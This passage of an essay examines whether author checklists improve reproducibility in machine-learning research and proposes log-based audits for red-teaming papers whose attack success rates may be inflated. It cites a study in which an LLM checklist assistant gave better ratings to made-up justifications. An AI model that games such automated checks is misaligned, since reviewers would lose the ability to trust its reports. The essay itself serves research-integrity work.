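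Machine-learning conferences have seen larger changes, but the evidence is harder to interpret. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports on NeurIPS 2019, which introduced a checklist for authors. About three-quarters of accepted papers linked to their code, up from less than half the year before. However, along with the checklist, the conference introduced a policy encouraging authors to share code, and code sharing was already becoming more common. A link also doesn't mean that the code works, as Angermeir and colleagues found in software engineering.

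*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences. It found that authors reported more details, such as model settings and summary statistics, after the conferences introduced the checklist. But authors claimed to release their code for only 46% of submissions. Neither study measured whether the papers' results became more accurate.

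A conference could test this for red teaming. It could require a randomly chosen half of the teams planning to submit attack papers to keep and publish full logs of their attempts. An independent group would then rerun every attack on the same open-weight model and measure the share of published success rates that were at least ten percentage points too high. If the requirement cut that share from 40% to 20%, the study would need about 80 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. The total of 160 is about twice the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review, so several conferences would probably have to take part.

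### Box-ticking

The usual objection to checklists is that authors learn to give the right answers without changing their work. Some evidence supports this. In the NeurIPS responses, 36% of papers marked error bars as "not applicable", which is surprisingly high for a field that relies so much on experiments. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers can truthfully answer "yes" more often, but an author who notices the pattern has a reason to answer "yes" in doubtful cases.

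Automatically checking checklist answers doesn't solve the problem if the checker has access only to what the authors wrote. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that reviewed authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist. Most authors who responded to a survey found it useful, but the paper also showed that the model would give better ratings to made-up justifications.

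Records are harder to fake convincingly than checklist answers. If a checklist asked whether it had reported every goal, the team behind the 84% claim might honestly answer yes, because it thought of the ten goals without valid candidates as outside the test. If the team had to submit its plan and its verdicts as data files, a short program would find 60 goals in the plan and 50 in the verdicts, without anyone having to read a harmful response or judge the team's honesty.

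The same approach works for several rows of the table. A program can recalculate the judge's error rates from a file of human labels and judge verdicts. It can also count the calls to the target in the log, for both the attack and the baseline, and flag any mismatch. A team could still invent the data, but this would clearly be deliberate and would take far more effort than ticking a box, because the team would have to invent hundreds of consistent entries. An auditor could also compare those entries with the provider's bills.

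Some items will still depend on trust or judgment. A program can't detect a human intervention that nobody logged. It also can't determine whether a team's definition of success is sensible, so the hibiscus rule would pass every automated check.

Even a perfect check of compliance changes little unless someone acts on the result. US law requires many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing, and a program can identify late ones from the registry's data. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials this way in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. By then, the regulator had not fined anyone. A conference can impose a penalty more easily, by refusing to publish a success rate until the authors account for the missing goals.
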